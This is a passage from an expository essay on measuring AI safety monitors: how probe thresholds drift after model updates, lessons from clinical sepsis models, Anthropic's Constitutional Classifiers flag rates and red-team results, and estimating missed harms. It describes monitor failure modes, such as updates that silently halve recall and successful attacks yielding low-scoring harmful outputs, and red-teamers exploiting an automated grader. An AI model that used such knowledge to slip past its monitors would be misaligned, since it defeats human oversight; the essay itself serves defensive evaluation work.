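A threshold can also fail when the traffic stays the same, because updating a language model changes the activations that a probe takes as input, even for old prompts. Shire and Kim (2026) isolated this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the language model with a newer version while keeping the probes, thresholds and prompts the same.

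They did this for 16 updates of publicly available models, two of them on two datasets, which gives 18 comparisons. For each, they trained five probes and divided the benign prompts 1,000 times between setting the threshold and testing it. The table shows some of the results:

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | AUC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
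| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 averages the ratios across all divisions of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two averages.) The AUC fell by 0.0058, and none of the other 17 comparisons had a larger change in either direction.

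AUC barely moved because the scores of benign and harmful prompts rose together. If the benign scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Recall also rose, but not enough to offset the additional false alarms. At the coding assistant's prevalence, those rates would mean about 255 false alarms for each true one before the update and about 1,900 after it.

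After the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, false alarms almost disappeared, but recall halved. This update is more dangerous because the monitor's owner might welcome the visible drop in false alarms. It was the only one of the 18 comparisons in which the false-positive rate fell by half or more, so the study can't show how common such failures are.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons. Eight of these were among the nine comparisons in the first phase, which mostly covered steps from base to instruct models. The other two were among the nine in the second phase, which mainly started from instruct models. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two phases, so they can't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

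The direction of the change also depended on the probe. For one OLMo-2 update, the false-positive rate rose almost sixfold when the probe averaged over the user's message, but fell by nearly half when it read the last position of the formatted prompt, with the layer reselected for that position. The owner of a monitor therefore cannot rely on someone else's results to predict the effect of an update. The study also covered only models with nine billion parameters or fewer.

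False alarms increased more for some kinds of benign prompts than for others. Shire and Kim tested the probes on 250 safe questions that sound harmful. Updating Mistral to an instruct model raised the share of these questions flagged by a probe at one middle layer from 5% to 48%.

Safety training can move a safety monitor's false-positive rate away from its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate typically differed from its target by a factor of about ten, compared with 1.6 after the same number of steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Each figure comes from a single training run.

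Smaller technical changes seem to do much less harm. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) changed only the model's numerical precision or the number of texts it processed at once. When probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed, and AUC barely changed. But these changes can also lead a model to generate different text, and where it did, 12.9% of verdicts changed, which matters for a monitor that reads replies. The probes classified film reviews and spam, and Khatri did not test them at strict thresholds.

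### Checking and re-setting the threshold

The owner of a monitor can detect most of these shifts without labelling anything new. Shire and Kim keep the benign prompts that set the threshold and score them again with the updated model. From the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores before (0) and after (1) the update, they estimate the change in the false-positive rate at threshold *T*:

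new rate / old rate ≈ [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₀)/*σ*₀)]

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean, and the update raises the mean by half a standard deviation without changing the spread. The threshold is then only 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. The check raises a warning if the estimate has at least doubled or halved.

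Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. A rule that gave a warning if AUC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70 caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Their estimate caught 91.8% of these cases and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. Counting the stored prompts that exceeded the threshold after the update did about as well, catching 93.6% and passing 88.6%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught 96.6% but passed only 54.3% of the others.

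For very rare events, these checks would need far more stored prompts. At a target of 0.01%, only one benign prompt in 10,000 should exceed the threshold, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none, both before and after the update. The formula would still give an estimate, but its accuracy would depend on the scores following a bell curve in a range where the company had no data.

If the false-positive rate has moved, the company can choose a new threshold from the new scores of the same stored prompts. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in the nine first-phase comparisons, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But they calculated that the rate after a single reset has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points around the 1% target. A company that needs 95% confidence of staying below 1% would have to use the stricter rule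 and let only four of the 1,000 prompts exceed the threshold, so it would lose some recall.

The stored prompts must also come from the population that the monitor now serves. Shire and Kim drew theirs from the same datasets as their test prompts, so their success is not evidence that the method would work on a new product. The company would have to store harmless conversations from the coding assistant itself, and treat each as one unit if an alarm sends the whole conversation to a reviewer.

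Re-setting the threshold to correct the false-positive rate does not guarantee the old recall. After the Mistral update to an instruct model, recall at the re-set threshold was 35% on one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on the other, down from 71%. In the remaining seven comparisons, recall stayed close to its earlier level or rose. The company cannot tell from benign prompts alone how recall has changed. It would also have to rescore the 12,000 harmful replies in its datasets after every update, and even then it would learn only about the kinds of harm those replies contain.

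## What happened to clinical models at new hospitals

Hospitals eventually learn what happened to most of their patients, while the owner of a monitor rarely learns which harmful replies it missed. Medicine therefore has the longest record of classifiers tested in new places against known outcomes. The most closely studied of these is a model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and is often fatal.

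### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems is a large American supplier of electronic health records. It built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model updates every patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

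*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Recall was 33% and precision was 12%, or about seven false alarms for each true one. Precision was this low even though sepsis was more than 600 times as common in these stays as harmful replies are in the coding assistant's traffic. Most of the 843 patients had received antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183 amount to one for every 38 stays with an alert.

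Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that the company called the threshold low, suited to a rapid-response team, and said that doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. Epic also said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. Hospitals do need a threshold that suits whoever responds to the alerts, but a higher one could only have increased the 67% of cases missed, and no threshold changes the AUC.

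Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 results for the first version and found a mean AUC of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval is for the average hospital. The interval for the next hospital, calculated from the same results on the logit scale, is about 0.50 to 0.78. Even this is probably too narrow, because nine of the results come from one network of hospitals and the other two from Michigan.

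*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's performance in Houston depended heavily on the time window used. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, recall was 14.7% and precision was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital visit, recall was about 41% and precision about 31%. But in half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, so the whole-visit figures count many late alerts as correct.

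### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can train further on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had done this local training. They set the threshold at each one to give a recall of 60%:

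| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | AUC | Threshold | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and its precision at the same recall was 7% to 14%. But the threshold needed for 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have gotten a very different recall.

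The recall of 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable then if no blood count is available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, recall there was about 42%.

A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. When each of the repeated predictions was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for each true one.

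The alarm unit explains only part of that difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so their second figure compares patients at the same stage of their stay. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, but giving higher scores to newly admitted patients does not raise a model's AUC in this comparison. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated single predictions and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours.

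### Why the figures differ between hospitals

A model's AUC or precision may be lower at a new hospital because the hospital defines the disease differently, treats a different mix of patients or sees fewer cases, rather than because the model is flawed.

The definition of sepsis matters a great deal because no single test confirms the condition. Epic developed the first version with billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

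*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by applying three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and the same scores from a locally trained second version of the model. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (a definition common in research), and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Sepsis-3 did not give the highest AUC, even though the model was trained on it.

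In the same data, the AUC depended on case mix. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, it was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis, compared with 10% of emergency admissions. The overall AUC therefore includes many comparisons between a very ill patient and someone who was never in much danger. A hospital that evaluated the model only on admitted patients would get a much lower AUC.

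A different mix of patients can also change a model's recall and false-positive rate at the same threshold. Patel and colleagues describe two tests of Epic's model for predicting death within a year, both with a threshold of 45. Among older adults in the community, recall was 23% and the false-positive rate was 2%. Among patients with metastatic cancer, recall was 63% and the false-positive rate was 30%, presumably because nearly all of these patients had higher scores.

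The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In the data Patel and colleagues obtained for those nine hospitals, the two with the most sepsis (about 12% of stays) had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56. Among the other seven, AUC had little relation to prevalence, so sicker patients are a more likely cause of the worse results than prevalence itself.

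Prevalence directly affects precision, as the table of four health systems shows. MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon and a third of Oregon's false-positive rate, but its precision was lower because sepsis was less than a third as common there. At Oregon's prevalence, MetroHealth's recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 50% instead of 20%.

The first version also had a more serious problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) counted only the scores from before doctors began treating a patient. Dutta and colleagues recount that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics that the team suspects some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. For example, the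 model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A classifier like this can rank patients correctly without giving doctors any new information.

The second version seems to have corrected much of this. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop in AUC when they excluded scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they excluded scores after the first order for a lactate test, another common response to suspected sepsis, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition was only 0.75.

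No study has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the first version's drop from about 0.8 to 0.63. Results for the second version suggest that the definition of sepsis mattered, although the model's design and local training had also changed. Epic's figures for the second version, based on Sepsis-3, were between 0.83 and 0.88, and the later studies that used Sepsis-3 found 0.82 to 0.92 per encounter.

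### A network that recognised the hospital

In an earlier and equally well-known study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new ones from the source of its training images.

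The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. A separate network could tell which of the two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images, so an image's source was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Ranking the images by their hospital's prevalence alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

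Most of the apparent drop in AUC, from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, came from pooling the two training hospitals, which had very different prevalences. The 0.931 is the AUC on their combined data. Measured separately, the same network's AUC was about 0.81 at Mount Sinai and 0.73 at the NIH, so it did at least as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) later confirmed, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, that image classifiers can depend on such shortcuts. Networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as markings on the X-ray, and did much worse at new hospitals. They had often learned from COVID-19 images in one collection and healthy lungs in another, much as Fomin's probes learned from malicious and benign prompts with different sources.

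### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Medical researchers call leave-one-group-out validation *internal-external cross-validation* when the groups are hospitals or studies, because it lies between internal and external validation.

Forecasts of a model's performance can be checked against a later study. Lu, Fridlyand and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Future will be Different than Today*, with models that use gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients will respond to the drug atezolizumab. They used data from 1,559 patients in four treatment groups from three earlier trials, and forecast performance both by dividing the patients at random and by leaving out one treatment group at a time. They then compared both forecasts with the models' performance in a later trial of 325 patients.

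The main measure was the difference in response rate between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of patients. For one type of model, the forecast difference was 34 percentage points with a random split and 18 when whole groups were left out. The actual difference in the later trial was 13. Leaving out groups also gave closer forecasts for the other two types of model, and for AUC.

The forecast of 18 points was still too high. One reason may be that two of the four groups came from the same trial, so when Lu and colleagues left one out, patients from the other were still in the training data. In simulations that generated the future trial by the same process as the earlier ones, leaving out whole trials gave almost the right answer. The real comparison involves only one later trial, and the outcome, response to treatment, is not a rare event.

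The sepsis studies provide another rough check. The four AUCs that Wong, Currey and colleagues report give a 95% prediction interval of about 0.62 to 0.97 for the AUC at a fifth health system, calculated on the logit scale. The two other studies of the second version found AUCs of 0.89 and 0.86. Both fall inside the interval, but it is so wide that almost any plausible result would have, and it would not have helped a hospital decide whether to buy the model.

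### How often AUC falls

In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) collected 2,030 external validations of models for heart and vascular disease. In 81% of those that reported an AUC, the AUC was lower than in the data used to develop the model.

The losses below are percentages of the AUC above 0.5, since a useless model scores 0.5. The median loss was 4% when the new patients closely resembled the original ones, 9% when they were somewhat similar and 17% when they were only distantly related. A model with an AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75, respectively. Larger losses were common, and some models did better on the new patients.

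The pattern is similar for deep learning in radiology. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 81% did worse on external data. About half lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about a quarter lost at least 0.10.

Epic's tools show how much the loss can vary even among models from a single developer. Patel and colleagues compared its reported AUCs with the averages from independent studies:

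| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The deterioration model held up well on average, but its results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

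These reviews can only include validations that someone carried out and published. Of the 1,382 cardiovascular models in the register that Wessler and colleagues used, 58% had never had an external validation. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the averages too high. For a famous model, the published results could instead be worse than is typical, because a poor result for a product used in hundreds of hospitals is newsworthy.

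The reviews also report more about AUC than about false alarms. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) reviewed 34 studies, all of which used AUC as the main measure, although prevalence ranged from 0.15% to 50%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the ratio of true to false alarms would be more than 600 times higher at 50% prevalence than at 0.15%.

### Leakage and the prediction of civil war

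Some models do worse on new data because their original results were never valid. One cause is *leakage*, in which a model has access during development to information it would not have in use. The 28 papers with record-wise splits that Saeb and colleagues found are an example. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 fields, several of them medical, that found leakage affecting a total of 294 papers. The kinds it describes include having no separate test set, preparing training and test data together, and using a predictor that is a stand-in for the outcome, as an antibiotic order can be for sepsis.

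Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field in detail, the prediction of civil war. Civil wars break out in fewer than 2% of country-years (one country observed for one year). Several papers had reported that complex models such as random forests predict these outbreaks far better than logistic regression. They found leakage in all four of the papers they checked that made this claim. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

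In one of these papers, Muchlinski and colleagues made the error when filling in missing values. They filled in the training and test data together, using a method that took into account whether a war had broken out. The filled-in values in the test data therefore contained information about the outcome the model was meant to predict.

Such hints can make a useless variable look predictive. Suppose a variable has nothing to do with war and is missing for half of all country-years. In the extreme case, the method fills in a very high value wherever a war began and a very low one everywhere else. The wars with filled-in values, half of the total, then rank above every peaceful year. The other wars rank above all the peaceful years with filled-in values and, on average, half of the remaining ones. The AUC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¾, or 0.875, although the variable has no predictive value.

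Leaving out one country at a time would not expose this error if the researchers had filled in the values before splitting the data.

### When an alert changes the outcome

Even a flawless test at a new hospital is hard to interpret if doctors can see the alerts. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, and the model flags 60 of them in time. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of those 60, the records will show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its recall will appear to be 50% instead of 60%, and the 20 alerts that led to successful treatment will count as false alarms.

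The error can also make recall look too high. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as infected only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. If this adds 50 flagged patients to the original 100 cases, and treatment prevents none, recall appears to rise from 60% to 73% (110 out of 150).

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which is mildly reassuring. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, and opposite effects on the recorded rate could cancel out. Ostermayer and colleagues also studied a live alert.

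Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. avoided the problem by running the model silently, calculating scores but showing them to nobody. Doctors still treated patients who looked ill, but the model didn't influence which ones. However, a silent test can't show whether the alerts help patients. Dutta et al. know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improves outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alerts began, but it identified sepsis patients by their billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no additional patient survived.

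## What production traffic reveals about monitors

Some of the sepsis studies ran the model silently and later compared its scores with the patients' records. A company can run a monitor silently too, but someone has to read the replies to know which were harmful. The company can count the monitor's alarms exactly, but it has to estimate precision by reviewing the flagged replies, and recall by searching the far more numerous unflagged ones.

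### Flag rates at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published such counts for several systems. Its Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that score exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and block those that score too high. A language model writes the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

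Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over the same model without classifiers. They measured this on 5,000 random conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

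Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They set the first two systems below, and the second stage of the third, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

| System | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each reply together with the request | 0.038% |
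| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 0.050% |

The last figure matches the flag rate in a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

The first two systems had the same target on the same public data, but one refused almost twice as much real traffic as the other. WildChat is an imperfect stand-in for current use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that the data dates from April 2023 to May 2024, and that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Both refusal rates came out below the target, although longer, more technical conversations might have been expected to raise more false alarms. Users welcome a low rate, but it can also mean lower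 recall, as it did after one of the Mistral updates.

Cunningham and colleagues describe their refusal rate of 0.05% as much lower than the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that difference can't be due to the new design, because their own implementation of the old design refused only 0.073%. The 2025 thresholds were also looser, allowing up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations and a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn ones.

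### Recall on new attackers

To measure how many attacks the classifiers miss, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people paid to look for a system's weaknesses. They included only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used in training, so this is a held-out-group test in which each group is a person. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe.

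That doesn't mean that recall was 98.6%, because an attack also fails if the language model refuses it or gives a useless answer, whatever the monitor does. In the 2025 results, on a sample of red-teaming queries, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% succeeded when both classifiers were added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. These prototype classifiers also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved method, applied to the same broad list of weapons, refused about 1.74% and let even fewer of these attacks through, although the red-teamers had not had a chance to adapt to it.

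The held-out people also closely resembled those in the training data. Both groups took part in the same kind of programme, with set questions and payment by results, whereas real attackers choose their own aims. Cunningham and colleagues used the same 7,000 exchanges to choose the weights for combining classifiers, which could overstate the combined systems' performance, though equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

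Stored attacks can't adapt to a new monitor, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the finished systems. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to the newest system, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic had also changed some of the questions and the rewards between the two tests, so this is only weak evidence that the newest system is harder to defeat.

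The labels are also uncertain, because a language model judged success by checking each answer against a list of expected details. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful red-teamers had mainly exploited this grading, and thought that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers.

### What a flag rate leaves unknown

As with the coding assistant's unlabelled traffic, a flag rate of 0.05% gives the false-positive rate almost exactly, but recall could be anywhere from zero to 100%. If 100 of every million outputs are harmful, precision could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

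*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a language model checked the work of agents that carry out transactions for users. The model's recall for known kinds of defect was only about 20%, so when it flagged nothing in one set of data, there was no way to tell from that result how many defects the data contained.

Precision is easier to measure in production than recall, because it only requires reading the flagged outputs. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of a million outputs, and reviewers find that 60 of those are harmful, so precision is 6%. The reviewers then read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful. By the argument that set the minimum number of harmless tasks for an alarm threshold, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of the unflagged outputs are harmful. That still allows for about 300 missed harmful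 outputs, so recall could be anywhere from about 17% (60 out of 360) to 100%.

| Unflagged outputs read, none harmful | Harmful outputs that may remain | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,990 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 60 | 50% |
| 200,000 | 15 | 80% |

Even the result in the last row depends on luck. If the monitor had missed 15 harmful outputs, a sample of 200,000 would probably contain about three of them, and reviewers who found three could only claim a recall of at least about 60%.

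### Searching where the misses are likely to be

A *stratified sample* makes better use of the reviewers' time. The company sorts the unflagged outputs into bands by score and reads a larger share of the bands where it expects more harm. It then scales up the findings in each band separately:

estimated misses = Σ (outputs in band × harmful share of those read)

With the same budget of 10,000, the result might look like this:

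| Score | Unflagged outputs | Read | Harmful outputs found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 30 |
| Low | 900,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 60 misses, for a recall of 50%. If there really were 60, a simple random sample of 10,000 would have had a 55% chance of finding none of them. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as the reviewers read a random sample of outputs from every band.

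However, the guarantee is now weaker. Even if the company finds no harmful outputs among 4,000 low-scoring ones, there could still be about 670 in that band, which would reduce recall to about 8%. The company can dismiss that possibility only if it has reason to believe that harmful outputs rarely get very low scores, but successful attacks on the monitor produce harmful outputs with very low scores.

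Sorting traffic by a different classifier's score can help reviewers find harmful outputs that a monitor missed. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, so one can give a high score to harmful outputs that the other scored low. In their final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which flags less than 1% of what it receives. Out of a million exchanges, about 54,500 reach the second stage but still pass, and a reviewer could start with those.

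Users' reactions can also reveal failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses language models to detect and diagnose failures this way. The method should work best when the failure harms the user, because someone who asked for attack instructions and got them has no reason to complain.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Most companies can't pay people to read 200,000 outputs, so they often have a language model grade them. The grader is also a rare-event classifier, with its own false alarms. If it marks 12 of the 10,000 randomly sampled outputs as harmful, scaling up to all unflagged traffic would give an estimate of about 1,200 misses.

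The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, subtracts the grader's false-positive rate from the share marked harmful, then divides the result by the grader's recall minus its false-positive rate. This is the same formula used to estimate prevalence under label shift, applied here with the grader's error rates.

If the grader's recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, the true rate is 0.022%, or about 220 misses. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, there would be almost 780 misses, and with 0.12% there would be none. Telling these false-positive rates apart would require running the grader on tens of thousands of outputs already known to be harmless.

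Most graders are far less accurate than that, or have not been tested on enough cases to show it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that wrongly matched 3 of 94 unrelated pairs of review comments, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. When the classifier marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as matches, the formula gives a negative number, which the paper replaces with zero. A grader with that error rate would be no use for finding one harmful output in 10,000.

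The company can avoid most of this problem by having people check the 12 outputs the grader marked. If two are harmful and the grader's recall is 90%, the estimate is again about 220 misses. It no longer depends on the false-positive rate, but it still depends on the grader's recall and is based on only two cases.

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on new outputs as on the outputs used to measure them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having the same grader mark two language models' answers to biology questions. The grader's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference turns small errors in the rates into large errors in the result. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models led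 to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. A company takes the same risk if it measures its grader's accuracy on the twelve datasets and then uses the grader on the coding assistant.

*Prediction-powered inference* needs a weaker assumption. People label a random sample of the actual traffic, and the grader marks both that sample and a much larger one. In the version Fiedler uses, the estimate is

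human rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate in the large sample − grader's rate in the labelled sample)

If the grader happens to mark unusually few outputs in the labelled sample, the second term raises the estimate. λ controls how much the estimate relies on the grader, and is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the human labels are right and the labelled sample comes from the same traffic. In Fiedler's simulations, the intervals from this method stayed close to their intended 95% coverage even when the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates failed.

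For rare events, though, the grader adds little. With the best λ and a very large unlabelled sample, the variance falls by a share roughly equal to the grader's recall times its precision. If people label all 10,000 outputs and the two harmful ones are among the 12 the grader marked, the variance falls by roughly one-sixth, and the interval is only about 9% narrower than without the grader.

### Laboratories' measurements of rare harm

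The rates in OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations depend on the same kind of measurement. Besides the figures for psychosis and mania, the company estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

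A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would flag 0.05% of messages even if none of them showed the signs it was built to detect. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall, and that small differences in measurement can change its figures a lot. Experts don't always agree on the labels either; clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's responses in these conversations were desirable agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases.

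OpenAI estimates that an update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80% in production traffic. A relative change is somewhat easier to measure than an absolute rate, because missing the same share of bad responses before and after the update doesn't distort it. A constant rate of false alarms, however, would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations found reductions of 39% to 52%, but this doesn't directly check the production figures because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the production figures compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5.

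*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined a less acute kind of harm. It used an automated system to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. The ratings mostly describe what a conversation could do to a user, because the researchers could rarely observe what happened afterwards.

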